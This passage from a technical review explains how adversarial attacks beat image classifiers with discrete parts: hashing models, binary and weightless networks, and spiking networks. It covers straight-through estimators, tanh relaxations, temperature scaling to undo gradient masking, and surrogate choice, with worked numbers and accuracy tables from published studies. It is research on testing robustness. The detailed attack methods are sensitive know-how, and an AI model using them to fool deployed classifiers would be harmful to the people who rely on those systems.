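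One defence they broke with it, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of bits. With ten levels, bit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers attacked it with a method made for discrete inputs, which left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced bit k in the backward pass with

min( max( x − k/10, 0 ), 1 ).

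The encoding is this function rounded up, not rounded down as they describe it. The slope is 1 for the bits that are on and 0 for the rest. This is a crude substitute, but accuracy still fell to 0% at ε = 0.031 and to 1% at half that ε. With adversarial training added, the defence had kept 80% accuracy under its designers' attack. BPDA cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

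BPDA does not improve on the true gradient where the true gradient works. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares BPDA with ordinary PGD, which uses the true gradient, on models that imitate the retina and the visual cortex. PGD always did better, but the comparison used only two pictures.

### With one target code, the two methods coincide

Suppose the loss depends on the code only through its inner product with one target code, so that L = φ(h·b) for some differentiable function φ. Write sₖ for the tanh slope at bit k, α(1 − tanh²(αzₖ)). An STE with this slope gives pixel i the gradient

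φ′(h·sign(z)) · Σₖ hₖ sₖ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ,

and the tanh relaxation gives it

φ′(h·tanh(αz)) · Σₖ hₖ sₖ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ.

The sums are identical, so the two methods differ only in the factor in front, which is the same for every pixel. If both factors have the same sign, PGD with sign steps moves every pixel the same way under either method.

In DHTA's loss, φ(u) = −u/K, so both factors are −1/K and the gradients are equal in size and direction. Replacing DHTA's tanh with a tanh-shaped STE would therefore not change the attack, whichever optimiser the attacker uses. This means that the gap between tanh(αz) and the real bit does not affect the attack, and the sharpness factor matters only through the bits' relative weights. The STE's gradient also saturates exactly as the relaxation's does and rounds to zero at the same point. The STE's one advantage here is that the program reports the true Hamming distance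 at every step.

With the least-squares version of HAG's loss, (u/K + 1)², the factors differ but stay positive until the last bit flips. With the STE, u then equals −K, so the factor becomes zero and the attack stops. With the relaxation, u never quite reaches −K, so the attack continues to push the outputs away from zero.

The factors can disagree when the attacker wants a particular distance instead of the largest or smallest one. Suppose the attacker wants to keep a 4-bit code at a distance of 2 from h and uses the loss u². In the running example, z = (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, 1.2) and h = (+1, +1, −1, +1), the real distance is already 2, so the inner product u is 0, the STE's gradient is zero and the picture doesn't change. The relaxed inner product at α = 1 is 1.16, so the relaxation pushes the output away from h and may change a code that was already at the right distance.

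The derivation does not depend on tanh, so an STE that uses the slope of any function μ moves in the same direction as an attack on μ(z), under the same condition on φ′. The clipped rule corresponds to an attack on z clipped to [−1, +1], and the identity rule to an attack on h·z, the raw pre-sign outputs.

The tanh relaxation approaches the identity rule as α goes to zero, because tanh(αz) is then close to αz and every bit has a slope close to α. The first half of DHTA's attack, 1,000 iterations at α = 0.1, is near this limit and so is almost an identity STE. ProS-GAN's loss uses the model's continuous output directly, so its gradient is exactly that of an identity STE applied to that output.

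### Two target codes

The two methods differ when the loss combines the Hamming distances nonlinearly, as Xiao and colleagues' loss over cluster centres does. They don't differ when the loss averages the distances over several codes, which is where Bai and colleagues start, because the average of several inner products with b is the inner product of b with the average code.

For example, an attacker may accept either of two codes and aim for whichever is closer. The loss is then

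L = −(1/K) max( h₁·b, h₂·b ).

Keep z = (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, 1.2), whose real code is (+1, −1, +1, +1), and let the two targets be

h₁ = (−1, −1, +1, +1)
h₂ = (+1, +1, −1, +1).

The real code differs from h₁ in one bit and from h₂ in two. The relaxed values at α = 1 are (0.664, −0.291, 0.050, 0.834), and they give the opposite ranking:

| | h₁ | h₂ | Code pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product, real bits | 2 | 0 | h₁ |
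| Inner product, relaxed bits | 0.51 | 1.16 | h₂ |

The gradients for the four outputs, using the same tanh slope in both methods, are:

| | ∂L/∂z₁ | ∂L/∂z₂ | ∂L/∂z₃ | ∂L/∂z₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STE | +0.140 | +0.229 | −0.249 | −0.076 |
| Tanh relaxation | −0.140 | −0.229 | +0.249 | −0.076 |

The two attacks push three of the four outputs in opposite directions. A smooth maximum, which weights each target in proportion to the exponential of its inner product, doesn't remove this conflict. It gives h₁ a weight of 0.88 with real bits and 0.34 with relaxed ones.

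Here the relaxation may give a better target than the real bits. Reaching h₁ means moving the first output by 0.8, while reaching h₂ means moving the second by 0.3 and the third by 0.05. The relaxed values reflect these distances, which the real bits discard. Which target is easier to reach depends on how the pixels affect each output, and neither inner product measures that.

Raising α above about 3.8 makes the relaxation favour h₁ too, but the first output, which has to flip, then has less than a hundredth of the third output's slope. The STE avoids this trade-off because it uses exact bits in the forward pass and allows any slope in the backward pass, so the attacker can combine a faithful loss with a flat surrogate.

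### Masks, and signs inside the network

A mask also depends on whether the attacker computes it from real or relaxed bits. PgA, for example, keeps a flipped bit in the loss until its agreement with the unwanted code falls to −0.8. With real bits, the agreement jumps from +1 to −1 when the bit flips, so the mask drops the bit immediately. Every margin between −1 and 0 then produces the same mask, which removes the protection against flipping back. An attacker who uses an STE for the loss should still compute the mask from z.

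The two methods differ most when the network contains sign functions before its last layer. The derivation above assumed that both methods compute the same z, but relaxing a hidden sign function changes the inputs to every later layer. Suppose two hidden values are 0.2 and −1.5, and the next unit adds 0.3 to the sum of their bits. The real network computes 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. With tanh at α = 1, the result is 0.197 − 0.905 + 0.3 = −0.41, so the next sign function would give the opposite bit. The attacker would then follow the gradient of a network that behaves differently from the real one.

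When Athalye and colleagues used their substitutes in both passes, their attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding. It didn't work at all against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans the picture with a generative model before classifying it. Both defences alter the input, so the whole classifier comes after the substituted step. In an ordinary hashing model, only the loss comes after the sign function, which is why substituting in both passes does no harm there.

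### When does a made-up slope point the right way?

Bengio and colleagues call the STE "clearly" biased but say that its gradient estimate has the right sign for a single layer of units, which is not guaranteed with more layers. A hashing model has a single binarised layer. The claim about the sign holds there if the loss is linear in the bits, because each output then moves towards the bit value that lowers the loss.

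Even this guarantee can fail when the loss is curved. Suppose the loss is (h·b/K − 0.4)² and one of four bits is wrong, so that h·b/K is 0.5 and the loss is 0.01. The slope is positive there, so a slightly lower h·b/K would reduce the loss, but the next lower value possible with four bits is 0, where the loss is 0.16.

*Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives the straight-through estimator (STE) by approximating both the loss and the noise distribution as linear. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) presents it as an unbiased estimate of a first-order approximation to the true gradient. Approximating the loss as linear adds no error if it is already linear. For curved losses the bias remains, including in the version that *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) gives for choices among many options, where a temperature sets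 the sharpness of the slope used in the backward pass.

The tanh slope α also corresponds to a noise level, with a smaller α meaning more noise. Suppose we add random noise to zₖ before taking its sign, drawn from a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails) of scale 1/(2α). The bit is then +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2αzₖ)), and its average value is exactly tanh(αzₖ). If the loss is linear in the bits, the relaxed loss therefore equals the noisy model's average loss, and its gradient is the true gradient of that average. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* makes the general point that a surrogate shaped like a noise distribution approximates the true gradient of a noisy network.

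### Results about training weights

Most theory of the STE concerns training, where the unknowns are the network's weights. Yin and colleagues studied a two-layer network with step-shaped units and random Gaussian inputs. The loss averaged over all inputs is smooth, so they could compare its real gradient with the coarse gradient. With the slope of a ReLU (zero for negative inputs, one for positive) or of a ReLU capped at 1, a small step against the average coarse gradient always lowers the loss, and training converges to a critical point. The identity rule lacks this guarantee because its coarse gradient doesn't vanish near certain poor local minima, so training can't settle there.

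The identity rule also did poorly in experiments on deeper networks. On a ResNet-20 with 4-bit activations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.16% with the identity rule, 86.59% with the ReLU slope and 91.24% with the capped ReLU slope. When Yin and colleagues started from the solutions found with the two ReLU slopes and continued training with the identity rule, the training loss rose, even with a tiny learning rate. A follow-up, *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020), extends the analysis to activations with more levels and gives guidance on choosing the slope.

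In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) study networks with quantised weights, which are rounded to a few allowed values. They prove that, with a small enough learning rate, almost any positive surrogate slope trains such a network in nearly the same way as a slope of 1, which seems to make the choice of surrogate slope unimportant. For this to hold, plain gradient descent needs an adjusted starting point and learning rate. Adam, which rescales each weight's steps by its past gradients, needs neither.

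The experiments used 2-bit weights and a surrogate built from pieces of tanh. On handwritten digits, with the adjustments for gradient descent, 98.31% of the final quantised weights matched those from the identity rule. Changing the learning rate by 1% had about the same effect, with 98.66% matching. On ImageNet the equivalence was looser, with matches of 68.94% and 75.64% respectively, although validation accuracy differed by only about one point.

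Schoenbauer and colleagues exclude quantised activations, and their result doesn't carry over to attacks on hash codes. In their setting, the surrogate slope for a weight multiplies only that weight's gradient. A positive slope can't change the gradient's sign, so an optimiser such as Adam, which mostly ignores gradient size, takes nearly the same step when the slope changes. In a PGD attack, each pixel's gradient is a sum over K bits, with each term multiplied by that bit's slope, so changing the surrogate's shape can reverse the pixel's step, as in the earlier two-bit example.

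The guarantee of Yin and colleagues doesn't directly apply to an attack, because it compares the coarse gradient with the gradient of a loss averaged over infinitely many Gaussian inputs. An attacker has one image and fixed weights, and the true gradient is zero, so the comparison isn't useful unless the attacker adds noise. The identity rule's instability also matters less in an attack. Its coarse gradient doesn't vanish when every bit is correct, but the attacker can check the actual binary code after each step and keep the best image so far.

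Recent work mostly studies STEs in training. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, derive how much data a two-layer network with binary weights and activations needs for STE training to reach the best solution. With noisy labels, training repeatedly leaves the best weights and returns to them. Training also fails on general non-Gaussian data unless the data are normalised first. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) examines how well networks trained with the identity rule on limited data perform on new data. *Compression Through Time* (2026) uses an STE to train classifiers that apply the sign function to the features just before their final layer, much as a hashing model does.

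*Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) may be more useful to attackers. Zeroth-order methods estimate a slope by comparing loss values at randomly shifted points. These estimates are unbiased but take many evaluations. The paper treats the STE as a biased estimate that takes little compute and that such comparisons can improve. An attacker could do the same with pixels, but if the loss is computed on the real bits, the shifts would have to be large enough to flip some of them.

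## What changes when the network is binary inside as well?

Hashing models use real numbers until their last step. Binary neural networks use bits for their weights and often for their activations, the values passed between layers. *SURGE* (2026), which presents a method for training such networks, puts the theoretical gains at 32 times less memory and 58 times faster computation. Their final scores are usually real numbers, and the attacker tries to change which score is highest.

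If only the weights are binary, the attacker can use the true gradient with respect to the pixels and needs no surrogate. The weights are constant after training, so the sign function that produced them does not lie between the pixels and the loss. If the activations are binary too, every hidden layer contains a sign function, and the attacker needs a straight-through estimator (STE) at each one.

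The same difference appears in training. *Layerwise Progressive Freezing* (Smith and Islam, 2026) replaces real values with bits one layer at a time, without an STE. Training succeeds when the layers are converted from input to output, but the reverse order leaves accuracy near chance, because a layer with binary activations blocks the gradient to all the layers before it. If only the weights are binary, the order makes no difference.

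### One surrogate slope per layer

The gradient for a pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the loss. In an attack on a hashing model, each path's term contains one surrogate slope, whereas in a fully binary network it contains one for every binarised layer the path crosses.

A tanh-shaped STE with α = 1 has a slope of 0.79 where a unit's value before the sign function is 0.5, and 0.42 where it is 1. A route through units that are all at 0.5 therefore gets 1.9 times the weight of a route through units that are all at 1 after one layer, 23 times after five layers and about 530 times after ten. The identity rule would weight the two routes equally at any depth. The clipped rule discards a route if any unit on it has a value outside the range from −1 to +1. If 80% of the units in each layer fall inside that range, independently of one another, only a third of the routes remain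 after five layers.

These errors are hard to measure because the true gradient is zero. *BinaryDuo* (2020) reports that surrogates shaped more like the step function improved accuracy only a little, and a large gap remained between networks with 1-bit and 2-bit activations. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* tested noisy units, which have a usable true gradient, and found that the clipped rule estimated that gradient poorly because the rule's slope didn't match the noise.

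Training results suggest that the damage grows with depth. Smith and Islam's method improved on the ordinary STE by 18.0 points for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and by less for shallower networks. *SURGE* adds a real-valued branch to each layer and subtracts a copy of the branch's output, so the branch cancels in the forward pass and contributes only to the gradient.

### Galloway and colleagues report resistance

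A poor gradient hinders training but might seem to help against attack. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, say they were the first to test this formally. They compared a full-precision network, a binary one whose first layer was full-precision, and a binary one with a small learned scaling factor in its hidden layers. The table gives the largest networks' accuracy on handwritten digits. In the last column, the altered images come from a small substitute network trained to imitate the one under attack.

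| | Unaltered | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Substitute's FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 74% | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 97.7% | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with scaling factor | 98.8% | 73% | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network looks very robust to attacks that use its own gradient, but at ε = 0.3 attacks that use the substitute's gradient do about three times as much damage. Adding the scaling factor leaves the network just as binary but removes almost all of its resistance to FGSM.

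Galloway and colleagues suspected gradient masking and found a likely cause: in a smaller version of the plain binary network, the final scores were about four times as large as in the other two networks, which saturates softmax. They also suspected that binary units make the gradient change abruptly, and thought this gave binary networks a more lasting advantage. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack works on the final scores and so avoids the saturated softmax. After 1,000 iterations of this attack, the plain binary network still had 19% accuracy, while full-precision networks had fallen to zero much earlier.

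Their most resistant network redrew the weights of one layer at random on every pass. It kept 71% accuracy after 100 iterations of the attack and 38% after 1,000. Each step followed the gradient of a slightly different network, so much of this resistance might disappear if the attacker averaged the gradient over many draws. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models that run on small devices, lists this averaging as one way to get around gradient masking in heavily quantised networks.

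### Khalil and colleagues search without a gradient

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, set the gradient aside and wrote the attack as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit whose inputs sum to a, the program adds a variable h that is 0 or 1 and requires

L(1 − h) ≤ a ≤ U h,

where L is a negative number and U a positive one, chosen so that a always lies between them. If h is 1, a can't be negative, and if h is 0, it can't be positive. These inequalities reproduce the sign function exactly, so the solver works on the real network. It looks for the pixel changes within ε that raise the target class's score furthest above the original class's.

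Given enough time, the solver finds the best possible attack, but the time needed grows quickly. With two hidden layers of 100 units and ε = 0.01, it took 27 seconds on average. With 200 units per layer it took 777 seconds, and at larger ε most runs reached the 30-minute limit.

A faster version, IProp, works backwards one layer at a time. It chooses activations in the last hidden layer that would favour the target class, then looks for activations in the preceding layer that would produce them, and so on back to the pixels. On networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 units, IProp changed more predictions than an iterated FGSM in nearly every setting. Starting IProp from the result of five seconds of FGSM often made it stronger, so the surrogate gradient was of some use.

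Khalil and colleagues attribute FGSM's weakness to the surrogate. They plot the scores of a network with three hidden layers as one pixel varies, first with the sign functions and then with the clipped identity in their place, and the two plots look quite different. But this replacement also changes the forward pass, which an STE leaves unchanged, so the comparison exaggerates the error of an STE attack.

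### Splitting the gradient in two

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, returned to gradient attacks and traced the apparent robustness to a fault in the gradient that a single scalar can largely repair. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255 in 20 steps of 2/255. A full-precision ResNet-18 fell to 0% accuracy, while one with binary weights kept 26.98%. More iterations did not help, and images made with the full-precision network's gradient lowered the binary network's accuracy more than images made with its own gradient. The binary network has no sign function between pixels and loss, so its gradient must have been vanishing for some other reason.

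By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a product of two parts:

∂L/∂x = ψ J.

The error signal ψ is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The Jacobian J holds the slope of every final score with respect to every pixel. Their product vanishes if either does. A very confident network, such as the ballot classifiers of Mahmood and colleagues, has an error signal close to zero.

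The remedy is to multiply all the final scores by a positive number β, the temperature scale, before softmax. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted class does too, but the gradient becomes

ψ(β) · β J.

Suppose a classifier gives scores of 60, 20 and 10 to three classes, and the class with 60 is correct. In 32-bit arithmetic, different values of β give these results:

| β | ψ, correct class | ψ, nearest rival | ψ, other rival | β × length of ψ | Nearest rival's share |
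|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | −0.024 | 0.018 | 0.0066 | 0.0031 | 73% |
| 0.01 | −0.56 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.0069 | 52.5% |
| 0.001 | −0.66 | 0.330 | 0.327 | 0.0008 | 50.2% |

If β is too large, the error signal vanishes. Part of it is already lost at β = 1, because the computer rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. The gradient still raises the other classes' scores a little but no longer lowers the correct class's score. If β is too small, the error signal is large, but multiplying by β shrinks the gradient.

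That shrinkage doesn't affect PGD with sign steps unless the gradient rounds to zero. A small β can still harm the attack by changing how its push is divided among the wrong classes. The last column shows the share that goes to the nearest wrong class. As β approaches zero, the attack pushes equally towards every wrong class, including those it is unlikely to reach, so with ten classes the nearest one gets only a ninth of the push.

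### Two ways to choose β

Gupta and Ajanthan's first method, network Jacobian scaling (NJS), uses the singular values of J, which measure how much J stretches or shrinks a signal in different directions. If these values are near 1, the error signal reaches the pixels at roughly its original strength. NJS therefore sets β to 1 divided by the mean singular value, estimated from 100 test images. For the binary-weight ResNet-18, the mean was 35.3, so β was about 0.028.

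That β might still leave softmax saturated, so NJS also keeps the correct class's probability at least ρ below 1. If there are d classes and γ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, this is guaranteed when

β < (1/γ) · ln( (d − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ ).

In the three-class example, γ is 50. With ρ = 0.01, the value in their experiments, the bound is ln(198)/50, or about 0.106. The exact limit is about 0.12. The bound is slightly stricter because it assumes every rival class is as far behind as the lowest-scoring one. With ten classes and the same γ, the bound would be 0.136.

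Hessian norm scaling (HNS) needs no ρ. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes when the pixels change. HNS tries 100 values of β for each image and keeps the one that makes this matrix largest. In a network of ReLU units, where J is constant in the neighbourhood of almost every image, the Hessian is

β² Jᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) J,

with p the list of probabilities. The factor β² removes it when β is small, and the bracket vanishes when one probability is close to 1, so the maximum lies in between.

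With two classes whose scores differ by g, the bracket is proportional to 1/cosh²(βg/2). The maximum is at u tanh u = 1, where u = βg/2, so β ≈ 2.4/g and the correct class has a probability of about 92%. The saturated ballot image from earlier had scores of 49.2 and −48.6, so HNS would set β to about 0.025 and raise the wrong answer's probability from 3 × 10⁻⁴³ to 8%.

Both methods are fast. On a ResNet-18, a single FGSM step took 0.015 seconds per image without scaling, 0.016 with NJS and 0.093 with HNS.

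### What scaling did to the binary networks

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with the 8/255 bound and 20 steps.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD | PGD, 20 random starts | PGD with NJS | PGD with HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
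| ResNet-18, fully binary | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| VGG-16, fully binary | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The fully binary VGG-16 appeared to keep most of its accuracy under attack but had almost no robustness. But architecture mattered as much as binarisation. A fully binary ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.49% under ordinary PGD, so there was hardly any gradient masking to remove.

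The measurements on the binary-weight ResNet-18 fit the explanation well. NJS raised the average length of the error signal from 0.006 to 0.54. Before scaling, about a fifth of the images seem to have had no gradient at all. This estimate is based on the average length of the gradient's sign vector and assumes that each image's gradient was either entirely zero or entirely nonzero. Without scaling, PGD failed on 29% of the images that the network classified correctly.

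It is less clear why scaling lowers the accuracy of the fully binary ResNet-18. None of its gradients contained zeros at the original images, yet scaling still reduced accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. The cause may be that scaling changes the balance between classes, or that it recovers the correct class's part of the error signal.

The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which uses gaps between final scores instead of softmax, gives similar results. With it, PGD reduced the accuracy of the binary-weight ResNet-18 to 0.00% and that of the fully binary one to 4.57%. Mahmood and colleagues used a modified version to restore the gradient in their ballot classifiers.

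In the fully binary networks, the gradient still passed through an STE at every layer, but it was good enough to bring accuracy almost to zero. Its errors matter more in a single-step attack, because an iterative attack can correct a bad step later. FGSM with NJS left the fully binary networks with 16% to 26% accuracy and the binary-weight ones with 3% to 6%. On a fully binary network with five hidden layers of 100 units, PGD with NJS changed more predictions than IProp at every ε tested, which weakens Khalil and colleagues' case against surrogate gradients.

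### Where scaling does not help

A small β is not good in itself. Gupta and Ajanthan also attacked networks trained on adversarial examples, where the error signal was already healthy, with an average length of 0.23 in the one they measured. The scores are accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-18:

| Adversarially trained network | PGD | β = 0.1 | NJS | HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.73% | 61.27% | 47.17% | 48.54% |
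| Binary weights (MD-tanh-S) | 41.34% | 54.22% | 40.76% | 40.67% |

Fixing β at 0.1 made both networks look almost 13 points more robust than they were. An evaluator who scaled the scores by habit would therefore overestimate robustness, which is the error that scaling is meant to remove. The chosen values of β improved the attacks by at most 1.6 points, and the binary network kept about 40% accuracy under every attack that Gupta and Ajanthan tried. Adversarial training thus gave the binary network resistance that better gradients did not remove, though it was less resistant than the full-precision network.

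On ImageNet they found no masking, and ordinary FGSM and PGD defeated the binary networks completely. Binary networks for that dataset usually keep their first and last layers in full precision and have scaling factors in between, so this result agrees with the effect of the learned scaling factor in Galloway and colleagues' experiment. The masking seems to come mainly from oversized final scores, which binary weights tend to produce when nothing rescales them.

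Scaling also can't restore a direction that is missing from J. If a clipped STE blocks the gradient along every path from a pixel to the output, that pixel's gradient is zero for any β.

### β and α compared

The temperature scale β and the sharpness factor α do similar work. Each multiplies the input of a function that can saturate, and neither changes the model's real output. For two classes they are mathematically the same. The probability of the correct class is

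½ (1 + tanh(βg/2)),

so β acts on the gap between two scores as an α of β/2 acts on a pre-sign output.

α sets the relative weight of the bits in a code, while β sets the relative weight of the rival classes. β also acts only at the end of the network and leaves the surrogate slopes inside it unchanged. An attacker of a fully binary classifier has to choose both β and the shape of the STE, but Gupta and Ajanthan varied only β.

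### Later tests disagree about binary networks

*ARBiBench* (2023) compared seven ways of binarising a network under ten attacks. The table gives normalised accuracy under four of those attacks. ε is 0.03, except for PGD on ImageNet, where it is 0.003 because the larger value reduced every binary network's accuracy to zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack limits the total change to the image instead.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, binary | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, binary |
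|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.87% | 0.00–4.64% | 2.46% | 5.72–26.33% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 34.11% | 6.56–24.90% | 26.62% | 39.87–68.22% |
| Square (uses scores) | 18.20% | 17.48–28.44% | 0.14% | 1.49–10.39% |
| Evolutionary (uses labels) | 37.79% | 78.51–81.66% | 49.46% | 79.11–84.03% |

Under gradient attacks, binary networks were less robust than full-precision ones on CIFAR-10 but more robust on ImageNet. Saturated softmax can't explain the whole ImageNet result, because the binary networks were still more robust under the Carlini–Wagner attack. *ARBiBench* attributes the result partly to the amount of data. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the full-precision network was more robust with 6,000 images per class, but the binary one overtook it as the number fell to 1,200. Errors in the STE gradient are another possible cause.

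Attacks that don't use gradients can also fail. On CIFAR-10, the binary networks kept about 80% accuracy under the label-based attack but less than 5% under PGD at the same ε.

Papers also disagree about transfer attacks. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* states that adversarial images made on a full-precision model often work better against quantised models than against full-precision ones, but in *ARBiBench* such images transferred poorly to binary networks on both datasets. Gupta and Ajanthan's transfer attack may have beaten PGD only because PGD performed so badly.

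Masking appears to fade when a network uses more than one bit. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit networks that classify brain recordings. Direct attacks reduced accuracy to about 22.5%, and attacks made on the full-precision version reduced it to about 22.7%. In one of the 8-bit versions, the gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the original's (cosine similarity 0.998). But Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, caution that earlier studies of quantised networks on small devices only reused standard attacks. Their two-step attack, designed for such hardware, outperformed the previous best.

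For small binary networks, exact solvers can determine whether a small change to the input will change the output. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) finds small sets of pixel flips that change a digit classifier's answer.

Some classifiers have no gradient anywhere. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, study models that put the input through a thermometer encoding, with one bit per threshold, then look up groups of bits in tables of patterns seen in training. A change to the input has no effect unless it crosses a threshold. For example, if the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the input values are 0.34 and 0.74, and ε is 0.07, each value can cross only one threshold, so at most two bits can change.

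In the standard version of these models, each group of bits gives a class at most one vote. If the winning class leads by more than twice the number of groups that can change, no attack within ε can succeed. Without such a lead, the models are vulnerable to random search on their scores and to images made using a differentiable imitation of the model. Adding thresholds puts more of them within ε of each value, and in tests on handwritten digits this could make attacks much more successful while barely changing accuracy on unaltered images.

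## What do attacks on spiking networks show about choosing the surrogate's shape?

Spiking neural networks provide the most direct evidence on how to choose a surrogate, because researchers have attacked the same networks with many different surrogates. These networks imitate nerve cells, which communicate in brief pulses. Each neuron keeps a running total of its input, called its potential. At every time step, part of the potential leaks away and new input is added. If the potential has reached a threshold, the neuron outputs a 1, called a spike, and its potential resets to zero. Otherwise, the neuron outputs a 0.

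Suppose the threshold is 1 and a neuron keeps half its potential from one step to the next. With an input of 0.6 at every step, its potential goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so it fires at the third step. With an input of 0.7, it fires at the second step and again at the fourth. Over four steps, raising the input from 0.6 to 0.7 adds a spike, but raising it only to 0.61 leaves the spikes unchanged.

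A spiking image classifier often receives the same pixel values at each of four or eight time steps, so the attacker faces a step function in every hidden layer at every time step. The usual attack uses a straight-through estimator for each step function.

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a device running a trained network stores its weights but not the surrogate used in training. Even an attacker with full access to the device therefore has to choose a surrogate.

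### Too narrow or too wide

In a spiking network, the surrogate's width around the firing threshold controls the trade-off between keeping a usable gradient and staying faithful to the network's real behaviour. Most of the gradient disappears if the surrogate is too narrow, because most membrane potentials fall outside it, but if it is too wide, neurons far from firing contribute almost as much to the gradient as neurons about to fire.

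*Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) compared seven surrogates under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures on which the attack succeeded. The first two networks have the same VGG-16 architecture, but the second took its initial weights from an ordinary network.

| Surrogate | VGG-16, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | Converted VGG-16, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | ResNet-18, ImageNet, ε = 0.0062 |
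|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 94.1% | 79.7% |
| Normal bell curve | 90.6% | 93.1% | 69.9% |
| Triangle | 89.9% | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 41.7% | 61.2% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 90.2% | 43.8% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 21.8% | 81.2% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 83.5% | 67.4% |

The piecewise exponential surrogate did badly on both CIFAR-10 networks but best on ImageNet. An evaluator who used only that surrogate on CIFAR-10 would have concluded that the networks resisted about four attacks in five. The choice of surrogate matters much less for training, since earlier work had found that several surrogates train spiking networks about equally well.

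The choice of surrogate also matters when the network has a defence. Xu and colleagues attacked networks trained with HIRE, which adds crafted noise to the input during training. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD succeeded on 31.3% of images with the piecewise exponential surrogate and 98.5% with the backward rule associated with HIRE's own training. On CIFAR-100, that rule reached 68.0%, while a triangular surrogate reached 95.9%.

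These tests varied width along with shape. The arctangent's slope falls to half its maximum at a distance of 0.32 from the threshold, and the sigmoid's at 1.76. The sigmoid may have done worse because it was more than five times as wide.

One response is to try many surrogates. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, attacked each image using surrogates of several shapes and widths, and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. With seven-step PGD, this lowered the accuracy of a defended CIFAR-10 network from 21.16% to 13.47%.

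### RGA and HART: attacks through the firing rate

Two earlier attacks simplify the problem by averaging over time. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, first checked whether the order of a neuron's spikes matters by shuffling it at random while keeping the number of spikes the same. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell only from 93.06% to 92.21%, so nearly all the information was in the firing rate, the fraction of time steps with a spike.

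Their rate gradient approximation (RGA) therefore backpropagates through firing rates instead of single spikes. For a neuron without leakage that receives a constant input, the rate rises linearly with the input and levels off at 1 when the input reaches the threshold θ. The slope of that curve would give the many neurons with larger inputs a zero gradient. RGA stretches the line to 2θ, which halves the slope but gives neurons with inputs between θ and 2θ a nonzero gradient. On a VGG-11 without leakage, a single FGSM step at ε = 8/255 succeeded on 93.74% of images with RGA, compared with 86.28% with the training surrogate.

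HART, by Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, keeps some of the timing. It removes the gradient's links between time steps and averages over them, but it computes a surrogate slope from the potential at each step:

(1/γ²) · max( γ − |u − θ|, 0 ).

The surrogate gradient is a triangle that reaches zero at a distance γ from the threshold. A large γ gives neurons with different spike timings similar gradients, so the attack relies mostly on firing rates. A small γ limits the gradient to moments when a neuron was close to firing.

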